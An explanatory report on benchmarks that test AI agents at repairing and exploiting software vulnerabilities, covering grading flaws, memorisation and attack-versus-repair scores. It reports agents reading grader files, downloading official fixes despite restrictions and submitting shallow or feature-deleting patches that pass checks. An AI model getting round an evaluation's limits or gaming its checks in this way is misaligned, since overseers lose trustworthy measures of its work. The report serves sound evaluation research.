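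CVE-Bench (Wang, Liu and Xiao, spring 2025) gives the agent a description of the flaw and sometimes its location. The builders wrote a test for each of the 509 CVEs that follows the steps of the known attack, and the score depends only on that test. The CVEs come from an existing collection, CVEfixes. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 51% of that collection's labels are accurate. CVE-Bench's results by language also look wrong, because the paper lists 127 JavaScript repairs and a repair rate of 17.8%, which would require about 713 JavaScript vulnerabilities, more than the 509 in the whole benchmark.

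In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws in C and C++ programs, all found by fuzzing (testing with random input). Meta's sample patching program gives a model the crash report and the source code of the functions named in it. The grader checks that the patched program compiles and that the original input no longer crashes it. The grader then fuzzes the program for another ten minutes and compares its internal state with that of the officially fixed version.

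On 113 of the simpler flaws, the models Meta tried produced a patch that stopped the crash about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws got one that also passed all the later checks. Even these checks were too lenient. Security experts reviewed 44 patches from one model that had survived the fuzzing and accepted only 5, while the comparison of internal states had passed 12. Meta's program could change only one function at a time and used models that are now old, so its success rate is a poor guide to current agents.

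SEC-bench followed in June 2025, with 200 CVEs in C and C++ projects. The agent gets a description, the source code and a working PoC. Grading is PoC-only, so a patch passes if the program compiles and the PoC no longer triggers an error report. An agent could therefore pass by deleting the vulnerable feature. The best agent repaired 34.0% of the flaws.

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,000 CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go programs, but only 230 of them have a working test environment. The researchers allowed two hours to reproduce each flaw, which was enough for 192 of the 442 flaws with a public proof of concept but only 38 of the 558 without one. The 230 are therefore mostly flaws with good public documentation.

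The agent in PatchEval gets a description of the flaw, and in one setting the vulnerable functions as well. The grader runs a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit and then unit tests, which check that individual parts of the program still work. In the original experiments, the best agent, SWE-agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 of the 230 flaws (23.0%) with the functions supplied, at an average cost of $1.13 per flaw. Without the unit tests, it would have been credited with 61 repairs. The same model without an agent repaired 52 flaws at about $0.02 per flaw. In the later *CVE-Factory* experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired about 32%.

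Gatti's CVE-Bench (2026) also combines security tests with a check for broken features. The security tests stay hidden until the agent has finished. Gatti had planned to use the maintainers' own tests, but many fixes came without any, so a Claude model wrote the tests instead. Gatti kept a test only if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. The agents had no command line, because they could have used one to look up the real fix in the project's history or online.

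The best model in Gatti's benchmark, GPT-5.5, solved 30 of 60 runs, but the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano solved 29. Some of the failures would be hard to notice in practice. In JupyterHub, a program for sharing coding notebooks, the vulnerable file contained two exemptions that let some requests skip a security check. One model found the right file but removed the harmless exemption, and its patch still passed every test of existing features.

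### CWE-bench

The company Collinear AI published CWE-bench on November 10, 2026. It contains 250 tasks covering 185 weakness types and eight programming languages. Agents in earlier repair benchmarks usually get a description of what is wrong. In CWE-bench, the agent gets a project's source code and a description of the system and the attackers it should withstand. The instructions leave out the weakness's name, its location and the number of places that need fixing.

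Each task starts from a real open-source project that once had a CVE. The builders add new vulnerabilities to it, so no published patch exists for an agent to remember. They also write exploits for these vulnerabilities and tests of the project's normal features. The score for an attempt is

R = S × F

where S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the feature tests still pass and 0 if they don't. On the file server, an agent that fixed all the handlers but one would get S = 0 and F = 1. An agent that disabled downloads would get S = 1 and F = 0. Both would score 0. If the score were the average of S and F, an agent that changed nothing would get half marks, because the untouched program still works.

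The builders wanted the checks to reject incomplete repairs but accept any correct one. AI judges examined patched programs, and people reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed with the automatic checks. The builders then added attacks to catch incomplete patches that had passed, and replaced checks that assumed a repair would be structured like the reference patch. They also made sure the project's old, published fix would not pass. The final score comes only from the automatic checks.

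Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested eleven models, with four attempts at each task and an hour for each attempt. The agents had no internet access. The table shows the five best models and the one with the lowest pass@1.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@1, public tasks | Pass@1, held-out tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 67.2% | 67.0% | $1.85 |
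| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | 67.8% | 63.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 58.0% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | 44.0% | 40.7% | $0.58 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence. They also ran in different harnesses, so the scores do not measure the models' ability alone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes within ten points of the leader at about a fiftieth of the cost. Attempting each of the 250 tasks once would cost about $10 with DeepSeek and $460 with Claude Opus 5.5.

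For repair, consistency matters more than pass@4. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other model, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 132. Opus has the higher pass@4 because it solved another 66 tasks on only some attempts, compared with 44 for Astra. This inconsistency is a drawback for someone who will accept the first patch.

#### Public and held-out tasks

Collinear AI released 100 of the tasks with their checks and reference patches. It keeps the other 150 private and tests agents on them on request. A model's pass@1 differed by an average of 2.7 points between the two sets, and the rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.82. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks but fourth on the private ones.

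For now, this similarity mainly shows that the two sets are about equally hard. It is not yet evidence against contamination, because the added vulnerabilities were new and the models should not have known the fixes for either set. The comparison will become more useful as newer models train on data that includes the public tasks. If their scores rise much faster on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely reason.

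#### What the score leaves out

An attempt counts as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. This scoring is reasonable for a customer, who gets no patch either way, but a model may score low because of its provider's policy rather than poor repair ability.

The added vulnerabilities may also be unrealistic, because deliberately inserted flaws could be easier or harder to spot than developers' own mistakes. The score does not penalize needless edits as long as the tests still pass, although a maintainer would have to review every one.

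CWE-bench covers far more kinds of weakness than earlier benchmarks, but only 19% of the 956 active entries in the CWE list. The best model solved about 80% of the tasks on cryptography and secrets, but only 58% of those on trust boundaries, where a program relies on data or requests that it should have checked. There are only 18 trust-boundary tasks, so their results are less certain than the overall scores.

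### Finding and repairing a flaw in one test

CWE-bench gives one score for finding and repairing a vulnerability, so a failure does not show which step went wrong. CyberGym-E2E, the Berkeley group's test of 920 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, grades the steps separately. In its patch-only setting, the agent gets a proof of concept (PoC) and the crash report. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the project and must find a flaw, write a PoC and repair the flaw. The benchmark runs the developers' tests to check that the patched program still works.

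Finding the flaw was the main obstacle. On the first 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% in the patch-only setting but 19.2% end to end. On all 920 tasks, the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.1% in the patch-only setting and 65.9% end to end. GPT-5.4 wrote a working proof of concept for 67.9% of the tasks, so it repaired about 97% of the flaws it could demonstrate.

The budget also affected scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% end to end with a $10 limit per task and 62.6% without one. Shi and colleagues explain that Opus costs much more per word than the other models, so a fixed budget buys less work from it.

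An agent can achieve an end-to-end success in CyberGym-E2E by finding and repairing any flaw, so a success does not mean that the project is safe. The grader checks separately whether the patch also stops the reference PoC. GPT-5.4's patches did so on only 22.2% of the tasks, about a third of its successes. In the other successes, it had fixed a different flaw and left the known one open. CWE-bench would count such a patch as a failure, because its score depends on the flaws that the builders added.

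Shi and colleagues also found a few shallow patches, which add a safety check where the program crashes but leave the underlying error in place. These patches still counted as successes. The researchers recommend that people review agents' patches before using them.

### Four other repair benchmarks

Several other recent benchmarks differ in where their vulnerabilities come from and the information they give the agent. The table uses figures from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who count C and C++ as separate languages. LiveCVEBench comes from the *CVE-Factory* paper, and *Vul4Py* (2026) focuses on Python.

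| Benchmark | Tasks | Weakness types | Languages | Source of the flaws | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 74 | 14 | Published CVEs | A bug report |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | 15 | 6 | Added to real projects | One of five levels of information |
| Vul4Py | 100 | 60 | 1 | Published CVEs | The CVE, with file and line hints |
| SecProbe | 353 | 151 | 6 | Added to AI-written projects | The software's specification |

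All four are designed to avoid some weakness of earlier tests, though this sometimes creates another problem. SecProbe uses new, AI-written projects, which models cannot have memorised but which may not resemble real software. PatchBench, another new benchmark, adds stricter checks of the patches.

LiveCVEBench presents each flaw as a user's complaint about symptoms and tests both security and normal features. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 42.3%, with a harness called Terminus-2, but scored only 27.8% with Claude Code. The researchers attribute the gap to Claude Code's instructions, which did not require the agent to test its fix, so it often treated the task as finished too early.

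Nearly all models did worse on LiveCVEBench's CVEs from after the model's release. One possible reason is that models remember the patches for older CVEs. Models also seem to know the older versions of these projects well, which helps them find the right code quickly. The researchers found evidence for this in their logs, where models took longer to make their first useful edit on the newer CVEs.

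On Vul4Py, agents repaired between 24 and 43 of the 100 flaws, while asking the same model directly for a patch repaired at most 5. On PatchEval, by contrast, an agent added almost nothing. The agents on Vul4Py cost 26 to 150 times as much as the direct request. One in eight Vul4Py patches that stopped the exploit failed the tests of normal features, almost the same share as for the best agent on PatchEval (8 of 61).

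### Attack and repair on the same vulnerabilities

Two studies tested attack and repair on the same flaws, which gives a fairer comparison than scores from separate benchmarks.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting them. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another organisation's project because the program never checked who owned it. In the attack task, the agent gets a description of the flaw, a login and the project's identifier, and must delete the project. In the repair task, it must fix the code. One successful agent added a condition to the database command so that it deletes a project only if the user's organisation owns it. The grader checks that the known exploit fails and that the program's other functions still work.

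In a summary of their first results, Zhang and colleagues describe two commercial coding agents as better at defence than attack. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

The second study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026), includes 209 published memory errors on which three agents attempted both tasks with the same crash information. The table shows those results and the main ones from BountyBench. In the "simple harness", which Zhang and colleagues built, the model works only through typed commands.

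| Flaws | Model and harness | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, 40 | o4-mini, Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| BountyBench, 40 | o3, Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| BountyBench, 40 | o3, simple harness | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| BountyBench, 40 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| BountyBench, 40 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple harness | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Published memory errors, 209 | GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 96.2% | 85.2% |
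| Published memory errors, 209 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 79.9% | 57.4% |
| Published memory errors, 209 | GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 77.0% | 83.7% |

On the memory errors, two of the three agents were better at attack than at repair. The third was slightly better at repair, but that difference could be due to chance. Among weakness types with at least ten cases, the gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.7 on use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. Opus exploited all 20 of these and repaired 11.

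#### Flaws that nobody had published

Heldt and colleagues also tested seven agents on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Four had real flaws that the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a protocol variant they constructed themselves. Each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the program working.

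| Software | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Which score was higher also depended on the agent. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well enough to judge, so the five cases are not a representative sample. They also warn that the two scores use different criteria, so an average of 0.60 for attack and 0.20 for repair would not mean an agent is three times as good at attacking.

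#### Skill or easier grading

The harness explains much of the gap between repair and attack scores in BountyBench. With o3, switching from the simple harness to Codex CLI raised the repair score by 55 points and the attack score by 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coding agents' tools for reading and editing files help more with patches than with exploits. Refusals may also have widened the gap, because the two Codex agents refused 11% to 14% of the time on safety grounds, and a model is more likely to refuse an attack than a repair.

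Lenient grading probably explains some of the gap between repair and exploitation, but probably not all of it. BountyBench tests each patch against a single exploit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some patches may pass without fully removing the flaw. Codex CLI with o4-mini repaired 36 flaws and exploited 13, so 23 of its 36 successful patches would have to be wrong for the gap to disappear. For Claude Code, 12 of 35 would have to be wrong. The coding agents' advantage in repair was therefore probably real, but it applied to flaws that someone had already found and described.

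SEC-bench's results are harder to interpret. Its best scores were 34.0% for repair and 18.0% for writing a PoC, but the repair agent received a working PoC, while the attacking agent had to write one. Attack grading was also stricter, because a PoC had to trigger the right kind of error in the right place.

Agents do not always score higher on repair than on attack, even when repairs are graded leniently. For the 209 memory errors, a patch passed if the program compiled and the known exploit stopped working, with no test of normal features, but two of the three agents still did worse at repair. The attack task was also fairly easy, because the agent only had to reproduce the effects of a known flaw and already had the crash report. Taking control of the program, as ExploitGym requires, would have been much harder.

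Heldt and colleagues also measured how often a repair that stops the original exploit fails against another one. They looked at 524 periods in which a defending agent had stopped the original exploit and then left the code unchanged while the researchers tried others. At least one other exploit worked in 92 of them (18%). Some of these periods involved unfinished work, so 18% is not the failure rate of final patches.

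In a further experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the five unpublished cases, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds that followed a change to the code by the defender. But the attacker also won if the patch broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so it is unclear how many of the 115 patches the attackers got around and how many had never worked.

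## Experiments on how patches are graded

Two experiments measured how much PoC-only grading, like SEC-bench's, overstates agents' ability to repair vulnerabilities. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) graded patches for 112 bugs in 84 projects, using tests that the projects' maintainers had written. In both experiments, the best models stopped the PoC on at least 90% of the tasks but passed stricter checks on only about 60%.

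### Stopping a crash without fixing its cause

Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland began with SEC-bench, where the best score in 2025 was 34.0%. On the current 300-task version, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC on 97.3% of tasks.

Many of the agent's patches were probably in the wrong place. A crash report lists the functions that were in progress when the program crashed. For 92 of the 300 tasks, the maintainers had fixed the flaw in a function not on this list. In 64% of these cases, the agent changed a listed function and still stopped the PoC.

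CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, shows how such a patch can fail. Mruby is a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as an array and read memory it should not have.

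The maintainers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead changed the virtual machine, adding a check at the point of the crash that the first argument was an array. This stopped the PoC, but other functions that read arguments could still crash the same way. And if the first argument was an array, the program passed the new check, used that array as the whole list of arguments and silently produced a wrong answer.

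### Patches that match the published fix

Shen and colleagues also examined whether agents were reproducing published fixes from memory. They scored how closely each patch resembled the maintainers' fix with a measure called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3T + 0.3K + 0.2S + 0.2D

T is the overlap between the edits' code, and K is the same overlap with extra weight on programming keywords. S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. The measure ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and it distinguishes adding a line from removing it. The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. Three security researchers also judged 100 patches by hand. They found that every patch above this threshold was substantially similar to the official fix, compared with only 1.1% of those below it.

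The table shows the share of SEC-bench patches above the threshold. In the first setting, the model received the faulty code and wrote a patch without tools. In the second, it worked as an agent with the whole project and the PoC.

| Model | Faulty code only | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the historical fix, compared with 11% for the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents find more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix.

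However, the matches may have other explanations. An agent can test its patch, so it may be right more often, and correct patches for a simple flaw tend to look alike. For example, there are only a few natural ways to write a missing length check. An agent may also have looked up the fix in the project's full history, which SEC-bench supplies, according to a survey by Le and colleagues. The 25% is therefore good evidence that many patches match the published fix, but weaker evidence about why they match.

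### How PatchBench changes old vulnerabilities

PatchBench is designed so that neither a remembered fix nor a check at the point of the crash will usually work. The researchers started with ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source C and C++ programs, and built each task in four steps:

1. They kept only flaws that the maintainers had fixed in a function outside the crash report's list.
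2. They reversed the official fix, which gave them an edit that puts the flaw back. They then searched for the newest version of the project in which this edit still worked, the PoC caused the same error and the official fix stopped it.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function. The old fix no longer fits the rewritten code.
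4. They wrote a reference patch by hand, removing any unrelated changes from the official fix. They discarded tasks whose official fix did not address the cause. One supposed fix, in the graphics library Skia, stopped the PoC only by changing the format of the test program's input.

On the finished tasks, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the same three agents. This shows that the agents weren't copying old fixes into PatchBench, but it doesn't prove that they had copied them on SEC-bench, because PatchBench's tasks are also harder. About 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning the agent had edited a completely different place from the reference patch.

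To grade patches, the researchers used fuzzing to generate more inputs from each PoC. They spent ten minutes on inputs that follow nearly the same path through the program as the PoC and ten minutes on a broader search. The first search added a median of 33 crashing inputs per flaw, and the second added 4. The fuzzing also produced harmless inputs, which crash neither the flawed program nor the one with the reference patch.

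A task counts as solved only if the patch prevents the crash for every crashing input. The patched program must also handle the harmless inputs without a memory error, produce the same output on them as the program with the reference patch, and pass the project's unit tests.

### Results on PatchBench

Eight of the 11 agents were general-purpose coding agents, and the other three were the leading systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. Most had a $5 limit per task. The table shows the three best agents, two others whose ranking changed with the grading method, and the average for all 11.

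| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Stopped all crashing inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

PoC-only grading inflated the average score from 45.3 to 83.1, a factor of 1.83. It also changed the ranking, because GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

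Dividing another benchmark's PoC-only score by 1.83 would not reliably correct it. The factor ranges from about 1.6 to 2.3 across agents, and PatchBench contains only flaws whose cause is away from the crash. Fewer than a third of SEC-bench's tasks are of this kind. The inflation is probably smaller on an ordinary mix of flaws.

When the researchers raised the spending limit to $25 per task, Codex's score rose only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

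About half of the patches that stopped the PoC but failed the later checks added a narrow guard near the crash. For example, Codex prevented an overflow in the chemistry program RDKit by enlarging one list just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs still carried the same bad values to other lists. Other patches damaged the program. One agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

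PatchBench's strictest requirement is that the patched program's output must match the output of the program with the reference patch. Without this check, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. The check could reject a good patch, so the researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and judged every one to be wrong.

They also found errors in the other direction. Of the Codex patches that passed every check, 7.1% (about nine) still left part of the cause in place. Without them, Codex's score would be about 55%.

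### Tests written by the maintainers

Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, judged patches with developer's tests, which maintainers had added together with their own fixes. Of the 112 bugs, 25 were in C or C++ programs, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. The researchers excluded bugs whose official fix came without a meaningful test. Each patch went through four stages:

1. Build: the patched program must compile.
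2. PoC: the grader runs the PoC ten times, because some flaws cause a crash only occasionally, and none of the runs may trigger the vulnerability.
3. Existing tests: the project's earlier tests must still pass.
4. Developer's test: the grader adds the maintainers' new test and runs the tests again.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows what the fourth stage adds. PHP's range() function makes a list of the values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or letters. The call range(9.9, '0') should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, even though the second endpoint is text, but it crashed PHP.

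Internally, PHP identifies each type of value by a number, such as 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. Inside range(), text that looks like a number, such as '0', evidently also counts as a 7. If either endpoint had a type of 6 or more, the function added the two type numbers together. It treated both endpoints as numbers if the total was below 12 and as text otherwise. For range(9.9, '0'), the total is

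5 + 7 = 12

so PHP tried to read 9.9 as text and crashed. (Le and colleagues give the crashing call as range(9.9, []), but the title of the bug report and the maintainers' test both have '0'.)

The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of whether either type is below 6. One type is 5, so PHP now treats both endpoints as numbers and returns the correct list. A more defensive patch keeps the addition and adds a check just before PHP reads the text. If either endpoint is not text, the function stops with an error message.

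Both patches compile, stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The developer's test runs range(9.9, '0') and compares the result with the expected list of ten numbers. The maintainers' patch passes this test, but the defensive patch fails because it rejects a call that PHP should allow.

#### Results for three Claude models

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models once each on all 112 bugs, with the same harness.

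| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the PoC for 101 bugs, but 33 of them failed the developer's test. The models scored almost the same on the existing tests, so adding those tests to a PoC check would have caught few of these failures.

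Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the PoC score rose by 12.5 points and the developer's-test score by 16.9. The share of PoC-stopping patches that failed the developer's test fell from 44% to 33%, so the gap is still large but narrowing. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that models are improving much faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying developers' tests.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a similar gap when it tested three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests failed the maintainers' new tests. The two studies share two authors and some of the same bugs, including the one in range(), so their results are not fully independent.

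### How the agent's information changes the score

Le and colleagues also varied what they told the agent, this time using only Claude Sonnet 4.0. They ran the agent with and without instructions for building and testing the project in one experiment, and with and without the PoC in another.

| What the agent also received | Bugs | Stopped the PoC | Passed developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | 25 in C/C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
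| Build and test instructions | 62 in Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Build and test instructions | 25 in Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| PoC as readable source code | 62 in Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| PoC as a file, mostly binary data | 25 in C/C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Build instructions made a large difference only for C and C++, where each project compiles in its own way. Go and Rust projects mostly use standard commands, which an agent can guess. The increase from 72% to 92% is five more bugs, but only two more passed the developer's test.

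The readable PoC had a similar effect in Go. The agent's patches stopped the PoC for 16 more bugs and passed the developer's test for four more. A Go PoC is a short program that shows which function fails and how to call it. The grader runs the same program in its second stage, so an agent that has the PoC can check its patch against part of the grading.

Le and colleagues infer that a binary PoC is much less useful, because it shows that some input crashes the program but not why. This is plausible, but their experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. With the build instructions, the agent already stopped the PoC for 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, so it could improve on only two.

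Two benchmarks that use the same bugs and model can therefore produce very different PoC scores if only one includes instructions for compiling the program. Scores on the developer's tests changed less, so they are a steadier basis for comparison.

### Answers left within reach

In some of the Northwestern runs, the test itself gave away the answer. Le and colleagues describe three cases, all with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

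- With web search switched on, an agent working on xz, a Go compression package, downloaded the official fix. It then wrote a patch that passed both the PoC and the developer's test, and cited the page it had used.
- An agent working on bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, had the project's full history. The bug report mentioned an earlier related bug, so the agent looked up how the maintainers had fixed that one and followed the old fix almost line by line.
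- In an early version of the researchers' harness, the agent could read the grader's files. One of them gave the location of the official patch, and the agent's edits to PHP were identical to it.

These are faults in the test's design. The agent that searched the history did what a human developer would do with a bug that had returned. Le and colleagues now delete the project's history and keep the grader's files where the agent can't read them. They also cut off the internet at the network level, because an agent with a command line can get around a disabled search tool.

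Such leaks may be common, because none of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in the researchers' survey blocked internet access at the network level. Leaks also affect general programming tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, which the research company Artificial Analysis dropped after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors whether their agent had access to the internet or the project's history during a test.

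### Correct patches marked as failures

Other faults lowered scores. In Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent fixed the bug correctly and also rewrote one of the project's tests to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same test, and their edits clashed with the agent's when the grader tried to add them. The grader recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. In one full run, such clashes appeared in about 32% of cases. The researchers' harness now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' changes.

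A second fault came from a hidden feature of Claude Code. Before running each command, the program had a smaller model check whether the command was safe. The researchers' system did not connect to that model, so each check stalled for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. At that rate, 15 commands would have used up the usual limit of 30 minutes per bug. The agent's own record did not explain the delay, so a tester could easily have blamed the model being tested.

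### Whether a developer's test rejects valid fixes

A more basic objection to developers' tests is that each was written alongside one particular fix, so it may reject a correct patch that works differently. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches used different code from the developers' own patches.

The best evidence that this causes wrong verdicts comes from general programming benchmarks, which also take their checks from maintainers' fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name the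 description does not give, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

These 49 or so tasks are about 10% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not review the rest. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken for various reasons. It explains that maintainers write tests to check a specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

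*SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for making such tests stricter, assumes that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests. OpenAI's examples show that some correct patches fail them, and stricter tests can make this problem worse. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the official patch.

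Le and colleagues accept that some developers' tests may be too narrow or incomplete. They recommend treating the score on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality and reporting it beside the PoC score. But they do not estimate how many of the failed patches were valid alternatives. The objection that a test is too narrow is weak in the range() example, because PHP's documentation allows the call that the defensive patch rejects, but it is much stronger when a test requires a particular function name or error message.

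Yu and colleagues answer only part of the objection. They compared patches that had passed the developer's test with the official fix, and more than 70% had the same effect. Many of the others were needlessly complex or slow. This suggests that a pass is fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether a failure is fair.

The 18 Codex patches that Shen and colleagues read are more relevant because they had failed a comparison with a reference fix. All 18 were wrong, but they came from a single agent, and the benchmark's own builders judged them. Wu and colleagues describe a less conclusive study of general programming patches, in which reviewers read 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

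#### When the official fix is incomplete

A test based on the maintainers' fix can also be too lenient, because the fix itself may be incomplete. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. But if the folder was /tmp/x/target, the check also accepted /tmp/x/target_EVIL, a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. The maintainers fixed this more than nine years later.

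P2Patch is a repair system that attacks its own patches. In tests on 101 vulnerabilities, it found another working exploit in 41% of runs after a patch had blocked the first one. The researchers also used separate attacks to test patches that Claude Code had written in a single pass. These patches blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the maintainers' official fixes stop, and 42.1% of those that the official fixes let through. An agent's patch can therefore miss some attacks that the official fix stops and block some that the fix lets through, and a single test based on that fix may not show this.

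PatchEval's maintainers found both problems in their own benchmark. In July 2026, they released *PatchEval-Verified* (2026) because some of the original tests were tied too closely to particular patches. The new tests check whether the vulnerability is still exploitable, and the maintainers warn that some official fixes may fail them. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 83.9% of the 230 flaws under the new tests, while the best agent in the original experiments repaired 23.0%. The models and harnesses also changed, so the difference between these scores does not measure how many correct patches the old tests rejected.

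In the Northwestern experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's true repair rate probably lies between the 60.7% that passed the developer's test and the 90.2% that stopped the PoC. Expert review could narrow this range. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such review as usually reliable but too slow for large numbers of patches. But only 33 patches in this case stopped the PoC and failed the developer's test, so experts could read them all.

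## The dispute over 1Password's study of AI-written patches

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a study in which 26% of AI-written patches fixed a vulnerability without side effects. In September, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reanalysed the data and reported that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the exploit. The two organisations counted different patches and defined "fixed" differently.

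### What 1Password tested

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in their makers' own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

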